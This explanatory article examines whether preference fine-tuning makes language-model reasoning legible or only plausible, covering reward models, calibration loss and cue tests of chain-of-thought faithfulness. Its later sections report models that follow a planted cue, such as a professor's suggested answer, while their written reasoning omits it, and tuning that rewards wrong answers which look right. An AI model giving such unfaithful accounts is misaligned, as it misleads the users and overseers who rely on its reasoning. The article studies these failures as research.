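# Does preference fine-tuning make model reasoning more legible or only more plausible?

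## Preference fine-tuning and the difference between legible, faithful and plausible reasoning

Preference fine-tuning is part of the training that turns a language model, a program that predicts text, into an assistant. People, or a model of their judgements, pick the better of two answers, and developers adjust the language model to produce more of the preferred kind. The method became widely known with ChatGPT in late 2022 and has been a standard stage in building chat models since about 2023.

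Many of these models also write out reasoning before or with their answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. Developers have suggested that in models tuned this way, such reasoning makes the model's decisions easier to follow and check. Preference tuning could have this effect, since a person choosing between two answers will usually pick the clearer one. But people also pick the more convincing answer, and on a hard question they may be unable to tell whether an answer is clear or merely convincing. Preference tuning could therefore make readers better at telling right answers from wrong ones, or it could just make them more likely to agree. The result depends a good deal on what the training rewards.

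### From predicting text to producing preferred answers

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) over trillions of tokens of text. The resulting base model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025; current version November 2026) gives an example. The base model Llama 3.1 405B completes the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush, then continues with text about an internet gambling law, plant breeders' rights and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which is built on the same base model, answers in two sentences and stops.

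The next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers train the model to imitate example answers token by token. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) set the pattern in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, which introduced InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. They hired about 40 contractors to write example answers and trained the model on about 13,000 prompts.

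The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of *K* answers contains *K*(*K* − 1)/2 pairs, so each prompt yielded between 6 and 36 comparisons. Any two contractors agreed about 73% of the time, which is respectable for such a loosely defined task but leaves a lot of noise in the labels.

Developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, usually a copy of the SFT model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. The training loss is based on the Bradley–Terry model's assumption that the chance of a person preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between the answers' scores.

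$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y_w* the preferred answer and *y_l* the rejected one. 𝒟 is the dataset of comparisons and 𝔼 an average over it. The reward model, with adjustable parameters *φ*, gives answer *y* the score *r_φ*(*x*, *y*). The logistic function *σ*(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*z*)) converts a gap in scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Minimising the loss trains the reward model to score preferred answers above rejected ones. The formula has no term for truth, so the score reflects whatever features distinguished the preferred answers from the rejected ones, including accuracy only to the extent that the contractors noticed it.

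In the last step, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts the language model to earn high scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the standard objective, which amounts to making this quantity as large as possible:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The language model in training is *π_θ*, with parameters *θ*, and *π_θ*(*y*) is the probability that it writes answer *y* to the given prompt *x*. The average 𝔼 is now over prompts and the answers that the model itself writes to them. The reference model *π*_ref is a frozen copy of the SFT model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two models' probabilities differ, and is zero when they match. The number *β* sets how heavily this difference is penalised. Without the penalty,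 the model could start writing kinds of text on which the reward model's scores are unreliable, or produce only a handful of high-scoring answers. Lambert calls the reward "at best a proxy objective", and a small *β* lets the model move further from the reference model to increase that reward.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the fact that the objective has an exact solution: the best model multiplies the reference probability of each answer by exp(*r*/*β*) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Turned around, this equation expresses the reward through the model's own probabilities, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the gap between two rewards for the same prompt, so the extra term cancels. What remains is a loss on the language model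 itself:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(h(y_w) - h(y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad h(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

The average 𝔼 is again over the dataset of comparisons, and the other symbols keep their earlier meanings. The new term, *h*(*y*), acts as an implicit reward that is positive when the tuned model is more likely than the reference model to write answer *y*. Training raises the winner's implicit reward relative to the loser's, with the strongest effect on pairs the model currently ranks wrongly. DPO is simpler than RLHF and takes less compute, but it uses the same information: a prompt, two texts, and a record of which text won.

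The preferences used in fine-tuning don't always come from people, and "preferred" can now mean little more than "written by a stronger model". *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a fully open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, and *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) breaks down the preference data used in Olmo 3's DPO stage. In 125,000 pairs, the chosen answer comes from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected one from a model with 0.6 billion, on the heuristic that the bigger model writes the better answer. A GPT model judged another 125,000 pairs, and 10,000 more cover multi-turn conversations.

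### Rewarding correct answers is a different method

Outcome-based reinforcement learning trains a model much as RLHF does, but rewards correct answers instead of preferred ones. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) replaced the reward model *r_φ*(*x*, *y*) in the RLHF objective with a checking function *v*(*x*, *y*), which gives 10 if the answer is verifiably correct and 0 otherwise. For school maths problems, the checker extracts the final number and compares it with the known solution. The working does not affect the reward, whether it is lucid or gibberish. Tülu 3 kept the penalty for drift at this stage, but Olmo 3 dropped it, according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026).

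The two methods can improve different scores. In the largest Tülu 3 model, DPO raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of how often a judge prefers the model's answers, from 30.4% to 49.8%. During the same stage, the score on MATH, a set of competition problems, fell from 63.4 to 59.9, although the score on an easier maths test rose slightly. Outcome-based training then raised the MATH score to 67.3 and barely changed the win rate. Lambert describes preference tuning as largely about style, with a smaller gain in capability, but rejects the idea that post-training as a whole is superficial.

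The effect of preference tuning is hard to isolate because a finished chat model has usually gone through every training stage, so comparing it with its base model measures all of them at once. Ettinger and colleagues made a cleaner comparison possible by releasing a checkpoint after each stage, plus variants that went straight from the base model to outcome-based training. The leading commercial models don't allow this because their developers run many rounds of training and publish few details. Several open-weight developers in 2026 train specialist models separately and then distil them into one, which also makes the effects of each stage harder to separate. The best-controlled evidence will therefore tend to come from models that are smaller, older or more open than the ones most people use.

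### The claim about transparency

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Anthropic, is a primary source for the optimistic view. It describes training a harmless assistant without human labels for harm. In a supervised stage, a model criticised and rewrote its own answers using written principles, the "constitution". In a reinforcement learning stage, a model picked the less harmful of two answers, and its choices helped train the reward model. According to the abstract, both stages can use chain-of-thought reasoning to "improve the human-judged performance and transparency of AI decision making", and the introduction refers to making decisions "more legible".

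Read strictly, this is a claim about written reasoning inside the training process, which is not quite the claim that preference tuning improves reasoning. But Bai and colleagues also chose an RLHF-tuned model over one that was only pretrained to write the judge's reasoning, on the grounds that it typically wrote a better chain of thought, and that comes close to the broader claim.

Bai and colleagues offer little evidence that their method makes reasoning more transparent. They had crowdworkers compare the models on helpfulness and harmlessness, and presented transparency more as a benefit of the method than as a measured result. With large models, asking for a critique before the rewrite made no noticeable difference to harmlessness scores. In samples from their 52-billion-parameter model, they found that the critiques were sometimes reasonable but often inaccurate or overstated, though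 the rewrites were generally less harmful. They kept the critiques partly because these "may provide more transparency". But it is unclear what a critique makes transparent if it is wrong and the rewrite would have been much the same without it.

### Three properties that "transparent" runs together

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two qualities that people tend to want in an explanation: plausibility, which is how convincing it is to humans, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the model's output. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility as being convincing regardless of whether the model was right or the explanation faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend,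 along with a persuasive explanation that has nothing to do with how the program reached the prediction. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, since the judge will act on it.

Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Researchers have to test faithfulness by intervening instead, for example by removing a hint that the written reasoning never mentioned and seeing whether the answer changes. A workable standard is that a chain of thought is faithful if it names what determined the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg think perfect faithfulness is probably unattainable and want researchers to measure it by degree.

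Legibility is a separate property. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained models to write maths solutions that a smaller model could check. Their paper, *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, calls an output legible if a reader can understand it well enough to spot any error. It contrasts this with explainability, which gives an account of the model's reasoning whether or not that reasoning is correct. A reader can verify a legible solution without knowing how the model reached it, and an output can have either property without the other.

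Suppose a user asks for 17 × 24 and adds that they think it is 408. The model writes out 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, and answers 408. Any reader can check this working, so it is legible. If the model would have endorsed whatever number the user proposed, the working is also unfaithful, because the user's remark determined the answer and the working never mentions it. Suppose instead that a model picks option B in a quiz and writes that it did so because B was right in the previous five questions. That explanation may be faithful, but it doesn't help the reader decide whether B is correct. A fluent proof that hides a false step behind "it follows easily that" might be merely plausible.

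An experiment in which readers get better at catching errors can support a claim that reasoning is legible, but it doesn't establish whether the reasoning is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the highlighted words and would make better decisions, even though the highlights would not reflect how the system works.

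### What raters like and what they can see

One reason to expect preference fine-tuning to make reasoning more legible is that raters like clear answers and their employers tell them to favour clarity. The instructions that Ouyang and colleagues gave contractors for their final evaluations put "Writing in clear language" first among the examples of helpful behaviour, and also listed avoiding long or rambling answers. A reward model trained on such judgements should favour orderly prose, which ought to make mistakes easier to find. Raters who find a mistake will presumably mark the answer down.

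Preference fine-tuning seems to work best when raters have the evidence in front of them. On tasks such as summarising a supplied text, InstructGPT made up information in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Some of that improvement may come from supervised fine-tuning, since GPT-3 had neither supervised nor preference fine-tuning.

Preference fine-tuning may not make explanations more faithful, because raters see only the text. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) point out in *Truthful or Fabricated?* that neither a reward model nor a human judge has access to the process behind an answer, so neither can check whether the explanation matches it. More careful raters would not fix this, because the text does not contain the missing information. An explanation that leaves out an embarrassing influence reads just as well as a faithful one, and may score better.

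The problem is less absolute for correctness. Errors are in principle visible in the text, and raters with more time, expertise or reference material will catch more of them. But training can only penalise the errors that raters catch. A wrong answer that looks right gets the same reward as a right one, so optimisation will favour it over a wrong answer that looks wrong. Raters' priorities also affect what gets rewarded. OpenAI told its contractors to put helpfulness above truthfulness when labelling the training data, and changed the order only for the final evaluations.

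### One rater and a hundred answers

This example uses invented numbers to show how a rater's approval of answers can change separately from their ability to judge them. A model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right, both before and after preference tuning. A rater who does not know the solutions reads each answer and accepts or rejects it. The last column shows a different possible result, in which tuning made the answers more legible.

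| | Before tuning | After tuning | If tuning had made answers legible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 60) | 50 | 56 | 56 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 40) | 16 | 26 | 10 |
| Approval | 66% | 82% | 66% |
| False positive rate | 40% | 65% | 25% |
| Rater's accuracy | 74% | 70% | 86% |

The false positive rate, which is the share of wrong answers that the rater accepts, rises from 16 of 40 before tuning to 26 of 40 after. The rater's accuracy counts right answers accepted plus wrong answers rejected, and it falls from 74 (50 + 24) to 70 (56 + 14). A developer who tracked only approval would see a 16-point rise and call the tuning a success, although the rater has become less accurate. In the last column, approval does not change, but the rater's accuracy rises by 12 points.

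The false positive rate can also mislead if the model itself improves. Suppose tuning corrects ten wrong answers that the rater used to reject, the rater accepts all ten corrected answers, and nothing else changes. Only 30 wrong answers remain, and the rater still accepts the same 16, so the false positive rate rises from 40% to 53% while the rater's accuracy stays at 74%. The rate rises because tuning removed mistakes that the rater could catch, so a larger share of the remaining ones are hard to catch. A higher false positive rate is good evidence that a model has become more persuasive only if the wrong answers before and after tuning were about equally hard to catch.

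## GPT-4's calibration before and after human feedback

A rater who can't solve a problem could still judge the answer sensibly if the model reliably indicated how likely the answer was to be right. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so about 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence should be correct. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it reported that the base model was very well calibrated on exam questions and the tuned model much less so. Later papers often cite this as a known drawback of RLHF. The comparison alone is weak evidence for that, because the two models differed in more than preference tuning, but better-controlled experiments have since produced broadly similar results.

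### Expected calibration error

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, compute it by sorting a model's *N* answers into *M* bins by confidence (they use ten) and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

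Here *B_m* is the set of answers in bin *m*, |*B_m*| is the number of answers in that set, acc is the share of them that are right, and conf is their average confidence. An ECE of 0 means perfect calibration. Some papers report ECE as a fraction and others as a percentage.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 50 answers at 60% confidence, of which 30 are right, and 50 at 90% confidence, of which 45 are right. Confidence matches accuracy in both groups, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0. After tuning, the model still gets 75 right but gives every answer at 95% confidence. All the answers now fall into one bin, where the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.95 − 0.75, so the ECE is 0.20. A user can no longer tell from the model's confidence which half of the answers most needs checking.

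ECE does not always reflect that kind of loss. A model that gave all 100 answers at 75% confidence would also have an ECE of 0. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, describe two measures that help. The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 means confidence does not help tell them apart.

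| Confidence on 100 answers, 75 of them right | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% on one half, 90% on the other | 0 | 0.165 | 0.70 |
| 95% on all | 0.20 | 0.228 | 0.50 |
| 75% on all | 0 | 0.188 | 0.50 |

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful for deployment because it ignores the actual confidence numbers. But AUROC more closely reflects whether someone can tell right answers from wrong ones, and considering it changes how several of the results below look.

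### OpenAI's two plots

OpenAI tested GPT-4 on part of MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. For each question, OpenAI recorded the probability the model gave to each of the letters A, B, C and D, and plotted these probabilities against how often the letter was correct. The base model had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.007. After reinforcement learning, it was 0.074, about ten times as high.

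The calibration error after human feedback probably understates GPT-4's overconfidence, because it is averaged over all four answer letters. If a model puts 95% on a letter that is right 75% of the time, its probability for that letter is 20 points too high. Its probabilities for the other three letters are too low by 20 points in total, or just under 7 each. The average gap over the four letters is then 10 points, half the gap for the chosen letter. Most later papers measure only the chosen letter, so their figures tend to be higher than OpenAI's for a similar amount of overconfidence.

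The plots compare GPT-4 before and after post-training, which included supervised examples as well as human feedback, so they can't show which of the two made its calibration worse. OpenAI also found that post-training greatly improved GPT-4's score on TruthfulQA, a test of resisting common misconceptions, on which the base model had been only slightly better than GPT-3.5. GPT-4's probabilities could still be quite informative. On questions from US medical licensing exams, *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that GPT-4's answers with an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, compared with 55% for GPT-3.5 at a similar probability.

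### Supervised tuning or preference tuning?

Zhu and colleagues attribute the loss of calibration to supervised fine-tuning. They trained the base model LLaMA-7B for three epochs (passes through the data) on one of two sets of instructions and answers: Alpaca, which a GPT model generated, or OpenAssistant, which volunteers wrote. They measured calibration on ordinary text, factual passages from Wikipedia and MMLU. Supervised tuning generally raised the ECE, and more epochs usually raised it further. Alpaca raised it more than OpenAssistant did, perhaps because Alpaca's examples are more alike. Running RLHF on the Alpaca-tuned model did not significantly worsen the ECE.

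This doesn't show that preference tuning is harmless to calibration. Zhu and colleagues used LoRA for the RLHF stage, a method that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of extra ones. In their supervised experiments, LoRA prevented much of the loss of calibration, so it may have done the same during RLHF. They also began RLHF from a model whose calibration had already worsened, and the rankings came from GPT-4 rather than people.

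Experiments that compare an SFT model with its preference-tuned successor mostly find that preference tuning further harms calibration. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, an SFT model, and a model trained with SFT and then DPO. The DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated.

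Nakkiran and colleagues measure confidence differently from OpenAI. They sample 50 answers to each question and group them by meaning, because a model can give the same answer as "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full sentence, and the first token alone doesn't show how confident it is in that answer. The share of answers in the largest group is the model's semantic confidence. The model is semantically calibrated if, for example, the largest group is right on 70% of the questions where it holds 70% of the answers. Over more than 650 experiments with models of up to about 70 billion parameters, nearly all base models were well calibrated in this sense when they answered in a word or a sentence. Many of the tuned models were not, and were typically overconfident.

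Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, found a similar pattern when they asked models to state their confidence on a scale from 0 to 10. They applied RLHF with proximal policy optimization (PPO) to SFT versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Across six datasets, accuracy generally rose, but ECE got worse and AUROC fell. In a separate comparison on commonsense questions, SFT models used a fairly broad range of confidence scores, whereas models tuned with PPO or DPO mostly gave scores near the top of the scale.

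*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) measured the expected calibration error of four preference-aligned models on exam questions. For the letter each model chose, the error was between 14.22% and 20.10%. Averaged over all the letters, it was between 8.7% and 9.8%, not far above GPT-4's 7.4%. These figures are probably not typical.

Xiao and colleagues chose models for their notably poor calibration and left out Meta's own tuned Llama 3.1 8B, whose calibration was decent in their tests. They also list Vicuna-7B, the source of the 14.22%, as an RLHF model, although its developers describe only supervised fine-tuning on user-shared conversations. Excluding it leaves three DPO models, at 15.55% to 20.10%.

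How researchers extract the confidence can also change the result. Oh and Hwang (2024), in *Does Alignment Tuning Really Break LLMs' Internal Confidence?*, compared base and tuned versions of open models from six families. ECE fell after tuning on some combinations of model and task. They then switched to static calibration error, a stricter metric that checks the confidence in every option, not only the chosen one, and took the confidence from the letters A to D instead of from the text of each option. With both changes, every model got worse on every task. But when they used another method of reading confidence from the text of the options, the stricter metric still improved in four cases, by between 1% and 6%. Oh and Hwang compared only base models with finished ones, so their result has the same ambiguity as OpenAI's plots.

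Both stages can probably damage calibration. Supervised tuning does so when the data is narrow and training goes on too long. Preference tuning tends to add further overconfidence, and the main contrary result came from a training method that protects calibration.

### Why preference tuning might inflate confidence

One explanation is that reward models give higher scores to confident answers. Leng and colleagues tested this with RewardBench, a set of prompts that each have a better and a worse answer. They added a random high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3) confidence score to each answer, and compared copies of the same answer that differed only in this score. The reward models consistently preferred the high-confidence copy, whether the answer was the better or worse of its pair. When the researchers attached high confidence to the worse answer and low confidence to the better one, the reward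 models picked the worse answer much more often than before.

This is good evidence about the confidence a model states in words, particularly because correcting the reward model also improves the tuned model's calibration. It is less clear whether this explains GPT-4's plots, because they concern the probability the model assigns to an answer letter, which raters never saw.

Xiao and colleagues offer an explanation that could cover the letters too. They call it preference collapse: if 70% of people prefer one answer to another, the tuned model often ends up producing the preferred answer much more than 70% of the time. The RLHF objective makes this easy to see, since its exact solution scales each answer's reference probability by exp(*r*/*β*). Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 70% preference corresponds to a reward gap of log(0.7/0.3). If the reference model found the two answers equally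 likely, the tuned model's odds are

$$\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi(y_l)} = \left(\frac{0.7}{0.3}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With a drift penalty of *β* = 1, the tuned model writes the preferred answer 70% of the time, matching the raters. With *β* = 0.1, the odds favour that answer by about 4,800 to 1, so the model almost never writes the other one. This happens even if the raters don't prefer confident prose and the reward model is perfectly accurate. Xiao and colleagues argue that this concentration of probability on one option carries over to the answer letters in multiple-choice exams, whether or not the letter is right. The formula doesn't prove this last claim, which is an observation about how models generalise.

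The pretraining objective also gives reason to expect good calibration before preference tuning. It penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. If the model is 70% confident on a class of questions but right only 60% of the time, it could reduce its average penalty by shifting some probability away from its top answers to those questions. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated, in a sense that includes semantic calibration, exactly when no adjustment of this kind would help. They argue, with partial proofs, that pretraining should find such adjustments whenever they are easy for the model to learn. A preference objective has no equivalent pressure, since lowering confidence from 70% to 60% does not improve the model's score if the raters' choices stay the same.

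Supervised fine-tuning uses the same penalty as pretraining, so on this theory it should be fairly safe. The harm that Zhu and colleagues found is compatible with the theory, which predicts calibration only on material like the training data. A model may not learn much about how often it is right on medical or legal exams from three passes through a narrow set of synthetic instructions.

### Confidence stated in words

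A tuned model can also state its confidence in an answer. A 2023 study found that the stated confidence of ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude was typically better calibrated than their token probabilities on three question-answering sets, often reducing the expected calibration error (ECE) by about half. So a tuned model with poorly calibrated token probabilities may still provide useful information about when its answers are right.

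The 2023 result is counter-evidence, but it compares stated confidence with token probabilities in the same tuned model. Leng and colleagues compare stated confidence before and after preference tuning, and find that its calibration gets worse. Both findings can be true, because an ECE of 0.10 for stated confidence is half the 0.20 for token probabilities but may still be higher than the SFT model's.

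Stated confidence can also be poorly calibrated in absolute terms. A forum post, *Are language models good at making predictions*, asked GPT-4 for probabilities on forecasting questions. Events to which it gave an 80% chance happened around 60–75% of the time, and events to which it gave 20% happened around 35–40% of the time. Forecasting is harder than trivia, so this doesn't contradict the 2023 result, but it suggests that good calibration on trivia may not carry over to forecasting.

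The format of a conversation also seems to affect confidence. According to *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer when the conversation presents it as their own than when the user supplies the same answer. This complicates any scheme in which a model checks its own work.

### Repairing calibration

The cheapest repair is temperature scaling, which leaves the model alone and rescales its confidence afterwards:

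$$p_j = \frac{\exp(z_j/T)}{\sum_k \exp(z_k/T)}$$

Here *z_j* is the model's raw score for option *j* and *p_j* is the resulting probability. Developers choose the temperature *T* using questions with known answers. A *T* above 1 flattens the probabilities but doesn't change which option has the highest probability, so accuracy stays the same. On a question with two options, a *T* of about 2.7 lowers a probability of 95% to 75%. That would bring the overconfident model in the worked example back to an ECE of 0, but the model would still give all its answers the same confidence, so its AUROC would remain 0.50.

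Xiao and colleagues compared this with calibration-aware fine-tuning, in which they trained the preference-tuned models on 3,000 exam questions and their correct answer letters. The table gives the ECE on the chosen letter for other questions from the same exams.

| Model | Before repair | Temperature scaling | Calibration-aware fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tulu 8B | 19.53% | 11.26% | 2.39% |
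| Vicuna 7B | 14.22% | 5.98% | 3.79% |
| Olmo 2 7B | 15.55% | 6.65% | 5.44% |
| Mistral 7B | 20.10% | 8.02% | 6.51% |

Accuracy rose slightly in all four models. Chat quality does not seem to have dropped, since a GPT-4 judge chose the repaired model's answers over the original's between 46% and 62% of the time. The advantage of fine-tuning was less consistent on a science exam not in the training data, where temperature scaling did slightly better for two of the four models. When Xiao and colleagues trained on calibration error alone, the ECE fell close to zero because the model moved towards random guessing, with an accuracy of 25%.

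Leng and colleagues changed the reward itself, retraining the reward model to score high confidence above low confidence on better answers, and the reverse on worse ones. Replacing the ordinary reward model with this one reduced Llama 3 8B's ECE on school maths problems by 6.44 percentage points and raised accuracy by 2.73 points. An ablation supports their explanation, since asking for confidence scores during training while keeping the ordinary reward model worked less well.

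Their other method keeps the ordinary reward model and adjusts its score:

$$r = \hat r + 2\,(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5)$$

Here *r̂* is the reward for the answer without its confidence line, *r̄* is the running average of such rewards, and *s* is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. High confidence raises the reward if the answer scores above average and lowers it if the answer scores below. This also reduced calibration error, but the adjustment is linear in *s*, so the model gets the most reward by stating either complete confidence or none. Both methods also tie confidence to the reward model's scores or the raters' approval, because neither checks answers against the correct ones. If a wrong answer scores well or wins approval, the model learns to state it with high confidence.

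A proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, avoids the first weakness because a forecaster does best by giving the true probability. Suppose the reward is

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

where *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *q* is the stated confidence. If the answer has a 70% chance of being right, stating 70% earns 0.49 on average, while stating 100% earns only 0.40. An honest model with a probability *p* of being right earns *p*² on average, so it still gains by finding better answers. But somebody has to know *c*. This makes the reward a natural fit for outcome-based reinforcement learning, and much harder to use on the open-ended questions for which developers rely on human preferences.

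Reinforcement learning does not have to damage calibration. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) used a model's own token-level confidence as the reward, with no human labels, and reported better calibration on maths and multiple-choice questions without a loss of accuracy.

### Measurements on newer models

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, measured the calibration of five newer open models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and GLM-4 families on seven benchmarks. For multiple-choice tasks, they used the probability of the chosen option as the model's confidence. For other tasks, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and used the probability of "Yes" relative to "No". Average ECE ranged from 0.111 to 0.256, and confidence tended to be near zero or one.

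They illustrate the practical consequence with a system that looks up documents only when the model's confidence falls below a threshold. With the standard Qwen3 4B, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions that triggered a search only from 25% to about 31%. After further supervised tuning, the same change increased the share from under 2% to over 80%, so an operator could choose how cautious the system should be.

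That further tuning was part of an experiment to find what caused the problem. Xie and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B on the same benchmark data in three ways. The model's developers had already used reinforcement learning as the last stage of its training. GRPO, or group relative policy optimization, is a reinforcement learning algorithm similar to PPO.

| Qwen3 4B | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
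| Before further training | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| With SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| With GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| With DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Xie and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) restores calibration while GRPO and DPO degrade it. The claim about SFT is well supported, although the training data included the question about whether an answer was correct, so SFT trained the model on nearly the same task as the test. The claim about GRPO and DPO is more doubtful, because both reduced the ECE. Xie and colleagues attribute the reduction to better accuracy, which automatically narrows the gap between an overconfident model's confidence and its accuracy. That could account for most of the fall with GRPO but only about two thirds of it with DPO. The better evidence against DPO is the lower AUROC, which means the model's confidence became a slightly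 worse guide to which answers were right. The experiment also starts from a model already trained with reinforcement learning, so it can't show what reinforcement learning does to a well-calibrated model.

Much less calibration data is public for the leading commercial models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports on nine recent models and model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them. OpenAI remains unusual in having published calibration plots for GPT-4.

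### Calibration and legible reasoning

Losing calibration does not in itself make reasoning harder to follow. OpenAI tested the probabilities that GPT-4 gave to single letters, without any written reasoning. A reader can check that 17 × 20 + 17 × 4 = 408 whatever probability the model gave to 408, and users of a chat assistant generally don't see token probabilities.

Even perfect calibration would not make reasoning legible. If a model is 80% confident in each of five solutions, a reader can expect about one to be wrong, but still has to find out which one and where the mistake is. Good calibration helps a reader decide how much effort to spend checking, but whether they then find the mistake depends on how legible the reasoning is.

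The loss of calibration still matters to readers when it shows up in the text. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite evidence that people are likely to act on a wrong answer if it sounds confident and to double-check a right one if it sounds hesitant. A model that sounds equally sure of everything should therefore gain approval for right and wrong answers alike, as we would expect if its reasoning had become more plausible but not more legible. The calibration experiments don't test this directly, since they measure the model's confidence and not the reader's judgement.

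Writing out reasoning can also affect calibration without any preference tuning. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models were well calibrated on maths problems when they answered immediately, but underconfident when they wrote out a chain of thought first. On school maths problems, the most common of the 50 sampled answers was almost always right but made up a much smaller share of the samples than its accuracy would justify. They argue that a model can't predict how likely it is to reach a given answer until it has done the working. Tuned models with a chain of thought were also underconfident on the school problems, but overconfident on harder competition-style ones. Poor calibration in a model that reasons at length is therefore not enough to show that preference tuning is the cause.

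Better calibration could make some readers less careful. *DiCal* (2026) proposes a way to recalibrate tuned models without retraining them, but warns that better confidence estimates may increase users' trust in outputs that can still be wrong.

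## Biased prompts: do models name the cue that decided their answer?

Written reasoning can be clear and well argued but leave out what determined the answer. Researchers test for this by planting a cue in the prompt, such as a suggested answer, and checking whether a model that follows the cue also mentions it. Ordinary chat models rarely mention it. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems at length, do so more often but far from always. Few experiments have isolated preference fine-tuning, so its contribution to these results is much less clear.

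### How the cue test works

Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, give the example of an MMLU question about which culture was once known as the temple-mound builders. A model thinks step by step and correctly answers Mississippian. The researchers then repeat the question, adding that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B, Hohokam. If the model now answers Hohokam, the professor's opinion probably caused the change, since nothing else in the prompt is different.

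A second language model then judges whether the reasoning credits the cue. In one response, the model wrote that Mississippian seemed to fit best but deferred to the professor, which counts as an acknowledgement. In another, it associated the Hohokam with temple mounds and never mentioned the professor. Someone who saw only the second response could not tell that it left out the cue.

The test measures how often the model switches to the cued answer (the follow rate) and the share of those switches in which the reasoning mentions the cue (the acknowledgement rate). If a cue changes 20 of 100 answers and the reasoning mentions it in 5 of those 20, the follow rate is 20% and the acknowledgement rate is 25%. Models also switch answers by chance, in about 1–5% of cases in Chua and Evans's tests, so the acknowledgement rate means little for a cue that models rarely follow.

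### From Turpin and colleagues to the tests of 2026

Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) introduced the test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 questions from 13 reasoning tasks. In one version the user suggested an answer, and in another the prompt contained worked examples in which the correct option was always A. These cues lowered accuracy by up to 36 percentage points. The researchers read 426 explanations for answers that followed a cue, and only one mentioned the cue.

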